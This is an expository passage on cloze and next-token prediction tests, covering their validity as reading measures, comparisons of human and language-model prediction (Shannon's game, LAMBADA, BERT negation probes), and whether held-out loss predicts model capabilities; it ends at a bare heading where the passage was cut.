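In 1971 the psychologist John Carroll argued that cloze scores depend on redundancy in the immediate context, and that no clear evidence showed they measure whether a reader has followed the main ideas of a text. He added that people could fill in blanks even in meaningless material if it kept its grammatical cues. Most English speakers would complete "the dax thanked him ____ the frim" with "for" without knowing what a dax or a frim is.

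To test this objection, a researcher can shuffle the sentences of a passage or show them one at a time. Each blank keeps its neighbouring words, but the reader can no longer follow the passage as a whole. If scores stay the same, the neighbouring words were enough to fill the blanks. Špetla and Foltýnek found at least 16 experimental studies of whether cloze tests are sensitive to context beyond the sentence. Three concluded that they are not: Alderson (1979), Shanahan, Kamil and Tobin (1982), and Markham (1985). The others found some sensitivity.

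A test can be sensitive to context beyond the sentence even when most of its blanks are not. Suppose 5 of the 50 blanks in a test resemble "trumpet" and the other 45 resemble "for". Removing the rest of the passage could then lower the average score by up to 10 percentage points, which would be detectable in a study with enough readers. The finding that the test is sensitive to wider context would be correct, and Carroll would also be right that most of the blanks don't require it. Another passage, or a different starting point, might produce no blanks like "trumpet". Studies can therefore have conflicting results without any of them being wrong, and it is more useful to ask how many blanks in a particular test need more than their own sentence.

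Several researchers responded by choosing the blanks deliberately, a method called *rational deletion*. Lyle Bachman, for example, removed words that readers could restore only by connecting sentences. The blanks are then no longer a random sample of the text, as Taylor's were, but an examiner doesn't need a random sample to compare readers. The test is less convenient to make, because somebody has to decide what each blank requires instead of just counting words.

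Another concern is that cloze tests may partly measure a skill specific to the task. Weaver and Kingston found in 1963 that cloze tests were only moderately related to a general factor of verbal comprehension, and more closely related to one another. They called what the tests shared "redundancy utilization", an ability to exploit the repetitiveness of language. Gibbs notes that most other studies found substantial correlations with standard reading tests. Both results can be true, since a score can reflect comprehension as well as a more specific skill at guessing words. Other researchers suspected that cloze favours people who are good at separating details from their surroundings, because cloze scores correlated with scores on a test of finding simple shapes hidden in complex drawings. In one study, however, a standard comprehension test correlated with the shapes test about as well, so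 this ability was not specific to cloze.

The score also depends on the resemblance Taylor had in mind, between a reader's habits and a writer's. People restore words more accurately in their own writing than in someone else's, and several researchers have used this to look for plagiarism. In a study by Glatt and Haertel (1982), students who had written an essay themselves almost never got very low scores on it, whereas some plagiarists did. Plagiarists could also score as well as the real authors, so a high score proved little. The same effect means that if two people understand a passage equally well, the one who writes more like its author will probably score higher on a reading test.

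Ashby-Davis objected in 1985 that filling in blanks is too unlike ordinary reading to be a valid test of it. People read a cloze passage slowly, with different eye movements, and they have to produce words, as a writer does. She held that a valid test must copy the real situation and must not test anything else. Few tests could meet the first requirement, and a vocabulary test works without meeting it. Her point about producing words is stronger. A reader who understands a sentence perfectly may still fail to think of the missing word, so the score reflects skill at finding words as well as comprehension. Multiple-choice versions avoid this problem, but someone has to write plausible wrong answers.

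### Does filling in blanks teach people to read?

Rankin wrote in 1959 that the cloze procedure had great potential for remedial teaching, although no one had yet reported research on it. The idea is plausible because a reader who restores a missing word has to attend to grammar and meaning at once. Jongsma's 1971 review, which Gibbs summarises, covered ten studies of the idea from 1962 to 1970.

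Six of these studies found no significant gain in reading. Friedman gave foreign university students 20 passages with every fifth word missing, and Blumenfield and Miller also removed every fifth word, with a class of 20 first-year college students. Guice removed only nouns, verbs, adjectives and adverbs, also with college students. Schneyer had sixth-graders fill in 200-word passages, which their teacher marked and returned by the next day. The sixth-graders improved no more than pupils who had not done the exercises. Bloomer and colleagues tested more than 1,000 pupils from four grades between the fifth and the eleventh, while Heitzman and Bloomer followed 125 ninth-graders over a longer period. Both projects compared several kinds of missing word. The kind made some difference, but neither project found a significant difference in reading comprehension.

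Two studies reported significant gains. In the earlier one, Bloomer had college students work through passages with every tenth word missing, and they had to reach a set score before moving on. In the other, Martin's 1968 study, 142 first-year college students received teaching and explained aloud why they had chosen each word. Kingston and Weaver, who also included teaching, concluded that cloze-like tasks could work with disadvantaged first-graders. The remaining study, by Roossinck, did not really test whether the method worked.

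Jongsma concluded that the evidence did not support cloze as an effective teaching technique, whether it supplemented ordinary reading lessons or replaced them. But he also criticized the studies. Most researchers handed out exercises and expected the pupils to improve by completing them, sometimes after as few as six sessions. Few had decided which reading skill they wanted to improve, so they relied on general reading tests that may not have measured it. Some changed the kind of missing word and the method of presentation at the same time, so they could not tell which had produced an effect. Many reports did not describe the difficulty of the passages, the pupils' reading levels or the comparison group's lessons.

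Many of the studies were also too small to detect a modest benefit. Schneyer's study had 66 pupils. If an experiment of that size split its pupils into two equal groups, a true gain of 0.26 standard deviations (the average effect of test preparation in the coaching studies described earlier) would be statistically significant less than one time in five. Schneyer's failure to find a significant difference is therefore weak evidence that the exercises did nothing. Small sample size is a weaker objection to the results from more than 1,000 pupils, although the researchers divided those pupils among several treatments.

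Schneyer thought that marking answers right or wrong had not shown the pupils why a word was right. In the trumpet example, a pupil who wrote "money" would learn that the answer was "trumpet", but not that she should have looked back to the opening sentence. He suggested that pupils discuss the reasons for each choice. Martin's successful study fits this suggestion, but it combined explanation with other teaching, so it cannot show which part helped.

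Jongsma was still cautious when he returned to the subject in *Cloze instruction research* (1980). According to *Cloze Procedure in the Teaching of Reading*, he thought it very dubious to give out cloze exercises indiscriminately in the hope of some improvement in reading, which he called the "shotgun approach". This criticism does not rule out using passages chosen to teach a particular skill.

Later experiments with narrower aims have had some success. Lee (2008) used passages with deliberately chosen blanks to teach vocabulary to learners of English, then tested whether they could use the new words in other contexts. Zou (2017) compared three ways to learn new words: cloze exercises, writing sentences and writing compositions. The groups' average scores on a later vocabulary test differed significantly, and the cloze group did worst. Zou argued that filling in blanks requires less active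 involvement because learners don't have to plan or organise anything. Cloze exercises may therefore teach some vocabulary but be a worse use of class time than writing.

An online experiment tested whether the choice of blanks matters, apart from the practice of filling them in. Olney, Pavlik and Maass (2017), in *Improving reading comprehension with automatically generated cloze item practice*, had 302 people take a preliminary test and read a text. One group then did nothing further and another reread the text. The other three groups practised with cloze items that were written by people, selected by software that analysed the language, or generated at random. The practice system adapted to each person's success with each item. On a test 24 hours later, only the group with machine-selected items did significantly better than the group that did nothing further, by 0.58 standard deviations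 (95% confidence interval 0.21 to 0.94). It also scored 0.49 standard deviations higher than the group with human-written items and 0.71 higher than the group with random items. These differences suggest that the random group scored slightly below the group that did nothing further.

In that experiment, filling in blanks helped only when people practised certain blanks. This is a single result, from about 60 people in each group, and it is surprising that software chose more useful items than people did. The practice also followed the reading of a single text, so the gain may come from retrieval practice rather than better reading.

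Together with Martin's study, this suggests that cloze exercises have a weak teaching effect that depends on which words are missing and on what learners do besides filling them in. The early studies were too small to show that the exercises teach nothing. Most of them also measured improvement with standardised reading tests, so they don't show how much practice raises cloze scores.

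## Do prediction tests measure the same thing in people and in language models?

People seldom take prediction tests, so their scores depend largely on what they already know of the language, whereas a language model has been trained on the test task itself. The foreign students in Friedman's experiment filled in 20 cloze passages, perhaps a thousand blanks in all, while Llama 3.1 405B predicted more than 15 trillion tokens in pretraining. A person and a model with the same score may therefore have quite different abilities.

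### Equal ability and equal scores

A test has *measurement invariance* across two groups if test-takers of equal ability can expect equal scores, whichever group they belong to. If $S$ is the score and $A$ the target ability, the expected scores must satisfy

$$E[S \mid A=a,\ \text{person}] = E[S \mid A=a,\ \text{model}]$$

for every level of ability $a$.

A test can rank people correctly among themselves, and models among themselves, yet still fail to compare people with models, so evidence that it works within each group doesn't show that it works between them. Suppose a person's expected score on a reading test equals her reading ability, while a model's is 3 points plus half its reading ability. A person with an ability of 4 would score 4, the same as a model with an ability of only 2, while a model with an ability of 4 would score 5. Subtracting a fixed bonus from the models' scores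 would not make the comparison fair, because the model's advantage shrinks as ability rises. At an ability of 6 the two would score the same, and above that the person would score higher.

The position paper *Stop Evaluating AI with Human Tests, Develop Principled, AI-specific Tests instead* (2025) argues that comparisons between populations are valid only if the test has this property. It also mentions a weaker form, metric invariance, in which a given difference in ability has the same effect on scores in both groups, but one group may score higher by a fixed amount at the same level of ability. An examiner could subtract that amount if she knew it.

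Questionnaires written for people have failed this requirement when researchers gave them to language models. *An LLM-Native Psychometric Instrument Reveals a Self-Report–Behavior Gap Across 25 Models* (2026) describes a 2023 study by Dorner and colleagues, in which three models tended to agree with statements describing a personality trait and also with statements describing its opposite. The models' answers also did not group into the five traits that people's answers do, even where the items looked consistent with one another. Jung, Lutz and colleagues (2025), in *Do Psychometric Tests Work for Large Language Models?*, gave 17 models tests of sexism, racism and morality. The scores did not match the models' behaviour in practical tasks, and some correlated negatively with it. Questionnaires are not prediction tests, but these results are a reason not to assume that a test validated on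 people works for models.

### Shannon's guessing game

Shannon was measuring English rather than the people guessing its letters, so he did not need measurement invariance. In *Prediction and Entropy of Printed English* (1951), he used their guesses to estimate the *entropy* of the language, which is the average amount of information each letter carries and also the lowest average loss any predictor can achieve. If the 26 letters and the space were all equally likely, the entropy would be about 4.75 bits per letter.

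In one version of the game, the player kept guessing each letter until he found it. In a passage of 102 letters and spaces, one player got 79 on the first guess, 8 on the second and 3 on the third, and needed more than five guesses for only 8. Shannon then replaced each letter with the number of guesses it had taken. An identical twin of the player, who would make the same guesses in the same order, could turn these numbers back into the text. The numbers therefore contain the same information as the text, so Shannon could use their frequencies to estimate how much information the text contains.

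The frequencies give only a range. Suppose a player finds 80% of the letters on the first guess and the other 20% on the second. Perhaps every letter was a choice between a favourite with a probability of 0.8 and an alternative with a probability of 0.2, which gives an entropy of 0.72 bits per letter. Or perhaps 60% of the letters were certain and the rest were an even choice between two, half of which the player got right at once. This gives only 0.4 bits per letter but produces the same guesses. In general, if $q_i$ is the share of letters that an ideal player finds on guess $i$ (with $q_{28} = 0$), the entropy $H$ of the next letter satisfies

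$$\sum_{i=1}^{27} i\,(q_i - q_{i+1}) \log_2 i \;\le\; H \;\le\; -\sum_{i=1}^{27} q_i \log_2 q_i.$$

For the main experiment, Shannon took 100 random samples from a biography of Thomas Jefferson. Without context, the best first guess is a space, which is right 18% of the time. The player's first guess was right 60% of the time with 14 letters of context and 80% of the time with about 100. With 100 letters, Shannon estimated the entropy at between 0.6 and 1.3 bits per letter, as if the player were choosing among 1.5 to 2.5 equally likely letters each time.

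The upper limit holds for any player, but it is higher for a worse player. Shannon could prove the lower limit only for a perfect predictor, though rough calculations persuaded him that it held for his human players too. Cover and King (1978), in *A Convergent Gambling Estimate of the Entropy of English*, pointed out that, except in trivial cases, neither limit would converge to the true entropy however long the game went on. They had players bet on the next letter instead, because the size of a bet shows how probable the player thinks a letter is.

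### People against small language models

In a widely cited 2020 presentation, Steve Omohundro reported a perplexity of about 12 for people and 20.5 for GPT-3. Shlegeris, Roger and colleagues (2022), in *Language Models Are Better Than Humans at Next-token Prediction*, traced the figure for people to a study in which people had only rated how human some sentences looked. That study's researchers estimated human perplexity by fitting a curve to the ratings and perplexities of a few weak models and extending it far beyond them.

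Shlegeris and colleagues ran two games with text from OpenWebText, a collection of web pages. In one game, 60 people guessed random passages one token at a time, seeing the right answer after each guess. They made 18,530 guesses. The players were staff or advisers of the researchers' laboratory or members of a Facebook group, and they earned $30 an hour.

On average, the players guessed 29% of the tokens correctly, while GPT-3 got 56% on the same dataset. Even GPT-Neo-125M, which has only 125 million *parameters* (the internal numbers that training adjusts), did better than every player. Practice seemed to make little difference. Seven people made more than 500 guesses each, which took roughly five hours, and scored between 26% and 32%.

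The other game estimated people's perplexity. Nobody can quickly assign a probability to each of about 50,000 possible tokens, so 54 players saw a prompt and two candidates for the next token. One was the real token, and the other came from GPT-2-small, an OpenAI model with 117 million parameters. The players estimated how likely a given candidate was to be the real one by choosing one of 11 probabilities from 1% to 99%.

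The researchers used 1,640 such answers to calculate how likely people considered other tokens relative to the real one. For example, suppose a player thinks only two other tokens are possible, one half as likely as the real token and the other a quarter as likely. Her probability for the real token is then 1/(1 + 0.5 + 0.25), or about 0.57. By this method, people had a higher perplexity than GPT-2-small.

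This estimate is much rougher than the accuracy figures because it covers only 120 prompts and some players found the scoring hard to understand. Overconfidence also raises perplexity sharply. Giving the real token a probability of 1% instead of 10% adds 3.3 bits to the loss for that token, so people who predict well but express their confidence badly will get a high perplexity.

GPT-Neo-125M scored better than all 60 players, but it probably didn't understand the web pages better than they did. Shlegeris and colleagues note that people write more coherent text than GPT-2. A writer needs only one good continuation, whereas a predictor has to weigh all the plausible ones, using clues that may have nothing to do with coherence. In one practice round, a news story from Maggie Valley, North Carolina, breaks off after "The marketing director for the", and the candidates are "Prairie" and "Hay".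 Maggie Valley is in Haywood County, so "Hay" is presumably the first piece of "Haywood". A player could understand the whole story and still miss this because she doesn't know the area or isn't used to words split into pieces.

The researchers tried to measure the effect of word fragments by counting only tokens that were whole words. This narrowed the gap between people and models considerably. But they could not tell whether it narrowed because the fragments had confused people or because the filter had removed rare names, which models know better. *The pitfalls of next-token prediction* (2024) also suggests that models may have done better because they store more general knowledge than people. It adds that a model that predicts the next token well may still plan poorly.

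Overlap with the training data is a less likely explanation for the models' higher scores. On another collection of text, GPT-Neo-125M predicted 48.1% of tokens correctly in passages from its training data and 48.3% in held-out passages. However, the study could not give people nearly as much practice as a model gets. Its results are good evidence that small models predict web text better than people do. But the scores clearly lack measurement invariance as a measure of understanding, because people who understood the text better than the models scored far below them.

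### Words that people can guess only from the whole passage

An examiner can also choose items that people can answer only by following the text. Bachman did this for cloze tests by judging which blanks required readers to connect sentences. Paperno, Kruszewski and colleagues (2016), in *The LAMBADA dataset*, selected passages by experiment instead. In one passage, musicians strike up a jig, people dance around a courtyard, and the narrator's feet start tapping. The last sentence reads "Aside from writing, I've always loved ____". The answer is "dancing", but without the rest of the passage it could be almost any hobby.

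The passages came from unpublished novels, which made it harder to guess the words from general knowledge. Paperno and colleagues first used four simple language models to remove passages whose last word was easy to predict, then drew a random sample of the rest. Each sampled passage went to one person, who read it and guessed its last word. If the guess was right, a second person tried. If both found the exact word, up to ten others saw only the last sentence and had three guesses each. The passage stayed in the dataset only if none of them found the word. About one in 25 of the passages that people read met these conditions, and the final dataset contains 10,022 passages.

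The language models that Paperno and colleagues tested got at most 0.1% of the missing words in LAMBADA right. Picking a random capitalised word from the passage did better, at 7.3%, because many of the missing words are names. The same models did much better on unfiltered passages from the same novels, where the best got 21.9%. The low scores on LAMBADA were partly a result of how the researchers built it. They discarded passages whose missing word similar models could easily predict, and they acknowledge that standard models were bound to fail for this reason.

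Later models did far better, with GPT-3 reaching a perplexity of about 3, whereas the lowest in the original study was 768. The two models' different vocabularies could not explain such a large difference. OpenAI put human perplexity at 1 to 2, though Shlegeris and colleagues note that OpenAI cited no source and was probably making an educated guess.

Researchers still routinely test new model designs on LAMBADA, as in *Diagonal Equivalence in State Space Models* (2026), but they don't all score it the same way. *SymbolicLight V1* (2026) reports more than 80% correct, but its test hides only the last token of the passage. If the tokeniser split "dancing" into "danc" and "ing", the model would see "danc" and have to supply only "ing". The paper warns against comparing its figure with standard whole-word scores. Recent whole-word scores for the leading models are hard to find, so it is unclear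 exactly how close they now come to a perfect score.

The filtering showed that people need the whole passage. A model might need only the last sentence, because it may have learned so much about which words follow which. It might also use the passage in a simpler way than people do, such as by repeating a recently mentioned name. This could produce some right answers, because the missing word appears earlier in more than 80% of LAMBADA passages, compared with less than 15% of the passages people judged. Paperno and colleagues reply that a reader still has to work out which earlier word fits. A tester could check whether a particular model needs the passage by repeating the last filtering step, showing that model only the final sentence. The four models in the original filter are far too weak for their results to settle this for today's models.

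### Negation and reversed roles

LAMBADA mixes many kinds of inference, so a wrong answer doesn't show what a model failed to use. Allyson Ettinger's *What BERT Is Not* (2020) uses more specific tests, taken from experiments on people's brain responses. The N400 is an electrical signal that appears about 400 milliseconds after someone reads a word, and it is usually stronger when the word is unexpected. Ettinger chose experiments in which the N400 did not reflect information that people use when they have time to think. These tests should be hard for a model that relies on simple associations between words.

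She tested two versions of BERT, a language model that Google released in 2018. One had 110 million parameters and the other had 340 million. BERT learned to restore hidden words from the words on both sides, so its training resembled a cloze test even more closely than next-token prediction does.

| What the model had to prefer | Smaller BERT | Larger BERT |
|---|---|---|
| The true ending of "A robin is a ____" ("bird", not "tree") | 100% | 100% |
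| The true ending of "A robin is not a ____" ("tree", not "bird") | 0% | 0% |
| A verb in the sentence where the roles fit it | 75.0% | 86.4% |
| The same, by more than 0.01 in probability | 31.8% | 43.2% |

The role items used pairs such as "which customer the waitress had served" and "which waitress the customer had served". In this pair, the larger version of BERT gave "served" a probability 0.6 higher when the waitress was doing the serving than when the customer was, and the smaller version 0.37 higher. Across all the role items, though, this difference was often no more than 0.01, while the average difference in human cloze answers was 0.233.

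BERT appeared to ignore the word "not" in sentences like the one about robins. It did better on more natural sentences, such as "Most smokers find that quitting isn't very ____". The larger version preferred the true ending in all of the natural negative sentences, though there were only a few. Ettinger's 2019 preprint suggests that BERT had probably seen more statements of this kind in training. It adds that people use language to work out what is true, whereas a language model learns whatever cues best predict words, and negation is often little help with that.

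This also makes the 0% hard to interpret. "A robin is not a tree" is true, but hardly anyone would write it, so a model could understand negation perfectly and still give "tree" a low probability. However, the larger model's two most probable endings for "A robin is not a" were "robin" and "bird", which is harder to reconcile with understanding negation. A person answering a true-or-false question tries to say what is true, while BERT was estimating which word the writer had used. The same items therefore give people and BERT different tasks, unless the examiner also asks people to predict the word.

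The original tests had only 18 pairs of simple negation sentences and 44 pairs of role reversals. In *Larger Probes Tell a Different Story*, Shivagunde, Lialin and Rumshisky (2023) used GPT-3 to expand each set to 750 pairs and tested 22 models. Scores were 20% to 57% lower than on the original sets. But BERT was quite sensitive to negation on the larger set, which suggests that the small test had given a misleading result. GPT-3 solved only 24.6% of the role items, although it had written them all.

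Other tests also found partial improvement. In *The Self-Contained Negation Test Set* (2024), a negation makes it contradictory to repeat a certain word, so a model that understands the negation should stop repeating it. The smaller BERT hardly changed its predictions. RoBERTa-large, a later model of the same type, repeated the word less than half as often but still made many contradictory predictions. *A Psycholinguistic Evaluation of Language Models' Sensitivity to Argument Roles* (2024) found that models, like people making quick first predictions, were only weakly sensitive to who does what to whom. However, the models' results varied across types of role change in a way that people's did not.

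*How Do LLMs Change Predictions Under Negation?* (2026) says that trouble with negation persists in models that generate text, but the studies it cites as evidence are from 2023. They tested models that are now several generations old, so we can't assume that the leading models of 2026 make the same mistakes.

### How closely do models match people's guesses?

A model can also be compared with people by checking whether it predicts the words they choose. In *On the scaling relationship between cloze probabilities and language model next-token prediction*, Jacobs and Grobol (2026) used 3,085 unfinished sentences, for each of which at least 100 people had supplied the next word. For "He hated bees and feared encountering a ____", people's most common answers were "hive", "swarm", "bee", "nest" and "wasp". The top predictions of Pythia-2.8B, a research model with 2.8 billion parameters, included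 "swarm", "bee" and "colony", along with word fragments that were probably the beginnings of "hive" and "wasp".

Across all the sentences, the model's probabilities had a correlation of 0.49 with the proportions of people who gave each answer. The model was much less certain than people were. When three quarters of people chose the same word, the model gave that word a probability of only about a quarter on average. Jacobs and Grobol repeated the comparison with only the words people had given, and the model still gave most of the popular answers too little probability, so the gap was not due only to the probability it gave to words nobody had chosen.

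Larger models in the Pythia family matched people's answers better. Smaller ones relied more on how often words follow one another in text, and those frequencies correlated only weakly with people's answers. The study covered one family of small models without post-training, so the trend may not hold for models trained to follow instructions.

Psychologists also use cloze answers to estimate how much effort a word will take to read. Language models' probabilities predict this effort better than cloze answers do. In *Clozing the Gap*, Nair and Oh (2026) found evidence for three explanations. One is that cloze answers are too coarse. A word that one person in 500 would choose will usually be missing from 100 people's answers, so it looks as unlikely as a word nobody would choose. The other two are that models distinguish better between words with similar meanings and that they give more accurate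 probabilities to rare words. Nair and Oh caution that people's own predictions may be less finely graded than the models' probabilities.

Earlier studies that Jacobs and Grobol cite found that larger models predict reading times less well than smaller ones, even though larger models better match people's answers on cloze (fill-in-the-blank) tests. This may be because filling in a blank depends more on meaning and distant context, while reading speed depends more on the words immediately before. If so, how closely a model resembles people depends on which human behaviour the researcher compares it with.

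## What does a model's error on unseen text say about its other abilities?

Developers compare language models with one another far more often than with people, and the easiest way to do so is to measure loss on held-out text. This requires no exam questions or marking, and developers can repeat it throughout training. But they usually want to know whether a model can do sums, follow a story or answer questions about a company's accounts. They use the loss as a stand-in for these abilities, assuming that a model that predicts text better will also be better at other things.

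This is to be expected, because a model needs arithmetic or factual knowledge to predict some words, as Jurafsky and Martin's unfinished sentences showed. Suppose an invoice lists 14 chairs at £23 each and then gives the total as a single token. A model that has learned only the format of invoices can predict a three-digit number, but if it gives all 900 equal probability, its loss on that token is 9.8 bits. A model that can multiply gives nearly all the probability to 322, so its loss is close to zero. In a novel, the name after "she gave the letter back to" may depend on who handed her the letter three chapters earlier. A model with the lowest possible loss would have to predict all of these tokens as well as the preceding text allows, so it would need arithmetic, factual knowledge and the ability to keep track of characters.

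No real model has reached that minimum, however. Most tokens in ordinary text, such as articles, punctuation and the second halves of words, require no arithmetic, so a model can lower its loss by predicting them slightly better without getting any better at multiplication.

### How an average hides an ability

Suppose a text has 100 tokens, one of which is the answer to a sum. Model A can do the sum. Model B can't, but it predicts the other 99 tokens slightly better.

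| | Model A | Model B |
|---|---|---|
| Probability given to each of the 99 ordinary tokens | 0.250 | 0.262 |
| Loss on each ordinary token | 2.00 bits | 1.93 bits |
| Probability given to the answer | 0.90 | 0.01 |
| Loss on the answer | 0.15 bits | 6.64 bits |
| Average loss over all 100 tokens | 1.98 bits | 1.98 bits |

The two models have the same average loss and perplexity, but A gives the right answer 90 times as much probability as B does. If B learned to do the sum as well as A, its average loss would fall by only 0.065 bits, or about 3%. B makes up this difference by predicting ordinary tokens slightly better.

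Real models with equal loss can also have different abilities. Ge, Xing and colleagues (2025), in *Capability Salience Vector*, measured the average loss per character of openly available models on questions from two well-known tests, MMLU (an exam covering 57 subjects) and BBH (a set of difficult reasoning tasks). Models with the same loss got different scores. Ge and colleagues then replaced the plain average with a weighted one,

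$$C = -\frac{1}{N}\sum_{i} v_i \log p(w_i \mid w_1, \dots, w_{i-1}),$$

where $N$ is the number of characters in the text and $v_i$ is the weight of token $w_i$. If every weight is 1, this is the ordinary loss per character. In the example above, a weight of 1 for the answer and 0 for everything else would separate A from B at once.

A small layer added to a language model assigns the weights, so nobody has to choose them by hand. An S-shaped curve then converts the weighted loss into a predicted test score. An algorithm adjusts the weights and the curve until the predictions match models' known scores. Using more than 50 open models, Ge and colleagues fitted the weights on the smaller models in each family and predicted the scores of the larger ones. The mean squared error was around 0.001, which corresponds to missing a score by about three percentage points.

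This method needs many other models' test scores to find the weights, and its 550 passages came from the same benchmarks whose scores it predicts. It is therefore not a general way to infer abilities from the loss on ordinary text. But the same token losses predicted scores better with unequal weights than with equal ones, so averaging seems to remove information about what a model can do.

### Models trained on the same text

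Loss is a much better guide when the models learned from the same data. In *LLMs on the Line*, Mayilvahanan, Wiedemer and colleagues (2025) analysed more than 6,000 checkpoints, copies of a model saved at different points in training. They changed one feature of the training at a time to see which ones affected the relation between loss on general text and loss on the correct answers in nine tests of common sense and school knowledge.

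For each way of training, the two losses followed a curve of the form

$$L_{\text{answers}} \approx K\,(L_{\text{text}} - E_{\text{text}})^{\kappa} + E_{\text{answers}}.$$

The two $E$ terms estimate the lowest losses that models trained on that data could reach, and $K$ and $\kappa$ are fitted to the checkpoints. If $\kappa$ is 1, the curve is a straight line.

Changing the model's size, the length of text it could take in or the training algorithm's settings had almost no effect on the curve. Changing the tokenizer usually shifted it only slightly. Even replacing Llama, a transformer, with Mamba, which updates a running summary of the text instead of looking back at every earlier token, made little difference. Changing the training data shifted the curve substantially. The figures below are for models with about 420 million parameters after roughly 8 billion tokens of training. FineWeb-Edu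 consists of web pages selected for their educational value, and C4 is a more general collection of web pages.

| Model | Training data | Average loss on five collections of text | Average loss on answers in five tests | Loss on MMLU answers |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Mamba | FineWeb-Edu | 3.63 | 3.88 | 2.14 |
| Llama | FineWeb-Edu | 3.58 | 4.04 | 2.24 |
| Mamba | C4 | 3.61 | 4.75 | 5.04 |
| Llama | C4 | 3.58 | 4.78 | 5.33 |

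All four models predict general text about equally well. Their ability to answer questions differs widely between the two sources of training data, but only slightly between Mamba and Llama models trained on the same data. Of the two models trained on FineWeb-Edu, Llama has the lower loss on text but the higher loss on answers. Mayilvahanan and colleagues also mention other researchers' finding that adding layers to a model during training changes how perplexity translates into accuracy.

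Lourie, Cho and colleagues (2026), in *Small-Scale Experiments*, call this relation the "perplexity-capability correspondence". They hold that models with the same perplexity have the same capabilities if they were pretrained on the same data. This claim goes further than the results of Mayilvahanan and colleagues, who measured loss on correct answers, because a lower loss does not guarantee more correct answers. On ARC-Challenge, a set of hard school science questions, their Mamba models followed the curve without ever doing better than chance.

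Some evidence extends the relation to accuracy. In *Bridging Compute- and Data-Optimal Pretraining*, Qin, Hamidieh and Alvarez-Melis (2026) studied what to do when a developer runs out of new text. They trained models with 14 million to 600 million parameters on samples from one collection, Dolma-3. Some models saw each document once, others saw the same documents up to dozens of times, and others also trained on paraphrases that a small language model had written as questions, tables or mathematics. Qin and colleagues plotted each model's downstream results against its loss on 5 million held-out documents.

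The models trained by repetition and by paraphrase fell on a single curve relating validation loss to average accuracy on five tests, including LAMBADA, where people can guess a passage's final word only from the whole passage. They also fell on a single curve for average loss on the answers to harder problems in mathematics, programming and general knowledge, which models this small rarely get right. So two models with equal validation loss had about the same average score, whichever way they were trained. Qin and colleagues go too far in concluding that validation loss is all one needs to know to predict downstream performance, since all the text came from one collection and an average over five tests can hide differences between them. The main text also gives no measure of how closely the points follow the curves.

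### Smooth losses and irregular scores

Developers also want to use the results of small models to predict how well a large one will do, which requires a regular relation between loss and score. *Scaling Laws Are Unreliable for Downstream Tasks* (Lourie, Hu and Cho, 2025) re-examined 46 tasks from an earlier study and found such a relation in only 18. In the other 28, scores got worse as loss improved, rose and fell again, scattered widely, showed no trend or suddenly jumped.

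This conflicts less than it seems to with the single curves described above, because models with equal loss can have equal ability even when that ability is hard to predict. Suppose every model scores 25% on some test until its loss drops below 2.5, and 70% after that. Two models with a loss of 2.4 would both score 70%, but nobody could have predicted the jump from models whose loss was above 2.5. *Small-Scale Experiments* treats models with equal perplexity as equally capable, even when those capabilities are hard to know in advance. Widely scattered scores are harder to reconcile with those curves, because then two models with equal loss get different scores.

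Part of the irregularity comes from counting right answers instead of measuring the loss on them. If a model raises the probability of the right answer from 0.05 to 0.10 and that of a wrong answer from 0.06 to 0.15, its loss on the right answer falls by one bit, but it still chooses the wrong one. Marín (2025) reports an extreme case in *Capability Ceilings in Autoregressive Language Models*, where older models stayed at about 20% correct on a sample of 250 mathematics questions while their loss on the answers fell by 31%.

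The 39% figure also depends on how the researchers ran the tests. On CommonsenseQA, a set of everyday reasoning questions, accuracy rose and fell in one study but improved steadily in another that used more answer options. On BoolQ, a set of yes-or-no questions, the first study found a trend, but the second, whose models covered a narrower range of losses, did not. Lourie, Hu and Cho describe their result as a finding about current practice, which better methods might improve.

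Lourie, Hu and Cho also found that the choice of held-out text can reverse a comparison between two sets of training data. One group of models was trained on C4 and another on RedPajama, a collection that includes computer code. On CoQA, a test of conversational questions about a passage, the RedPajama models did better than C4 models with the same loss on C4 text. When the same models and answers were compared using loss on program code instead, the C4 models did better than RedPajama models with the same loss. A likely reason is that C4 contains little code. A model trained on it has to be larger, or train for longer, to predict code as well as a RedPajama model does, which also makes it better at answering questions in English.

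### Confident mistakes

Loss depends on how confident a model is as well as on how often it is right. Veličković, Barbero and colleagues (2026), in *Perplexity Cannot Always Tell Right from Wrong*, illustrate this with a model that chooses between two answers. It is right in a share $a$ of cases and always gives its choice the same probability $c$, so its loss is

$$-a\log_2 c-(1-a)\log_2(1-c).$$

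A model that is right 80% of the time and gives its choice a probability of 0.8 has a loss of 0.72 bits. Another model might be right 90% of the time but always give its choice a probability of 0.999. Its loss would be 1.00 bits, because each mistake adds almost 10 bits to the total. A developer who chose the model with the lower loss would choose the less accurate one.

To see how often this happens in practice, Veličković and colleagues trained a small transformer to tell whether a string of zeros and ones contains an odd number of ones, saving a copy every 100 training steps. On new strings of up to 16 digits, the length used in training, copies with lower loss were nearly always more accurate (the correlation between loss and accuracy was −0.94). On strings of 128 digits, the correlation was positive, meaning that copies with lower loss tended to be less accurate. The most accurate copy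 had one of the highest losses and was also one of the most confident.

The paper also proves that a model copying a string of zeros and ones can get the answer wrong while its loss on that answer is close to zero. The proof covers transformers with most of the common ways of encoding token positions, and assumes that the model always outputs its most probable digit. It also assumes that for some infinite string, such as all zeros, the model can copy the first $N$ digits for any $N$, giving each correct digit a probability of at least $1-\gamma$, where $\gamma$ is less than one half.

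Now change one of the $N$ zeros to a one. By an earlier theorem, a model of this kind gives almost the same output for two inputs of equal length if they differ in a small enough share of their digits and end in the same symbol. In a long enough string, one digit is a small enough share. The model therefore outputs all zeros again, which is now a wrong copy. Its loss on the changed digit is high, but it can't be infinite, because the proof assumes that the model's probabilities never fall below some tiny minimum. As $N$ grows, the average over all the digits dilutes this one error. For any $\varepsilon > 0$, however small, a long enough string with one changed digit has

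$$\text{loss} < -\log(1-\gamma)+\varepsilon.$$

Suppose the string has 1,000 digits, and the model gives the correct digit a probability of 0.999 everywhere except at the changed digit, where it gives 0.001. Its average loss is only about 0.011 bits per digit, but it copies the changed digit incorrectly. A model that gives every correct digit a probability of 0.9 would copy the whole string correctly with a loss of 0.15 bits per digit, more than ten times as high.

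Veličković and colleagues tested the prediction on a small transformer and on Google's Gemma 3 4B. In both, the losses on a string of zeros and on the same string ending in a one got closer as the strings got longer, while the probability of copying the one correctly fell sharply. The results for Gemma were noisy, partly because the model sometimes predicted an early stop. The proof shows that such inputs must exist for any model that meets its assumptions, but not how common they are in ordinary text. In practice, the result matters most for long answers where every digit has to be right, such as account numbers.

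### When the same training data are not enough

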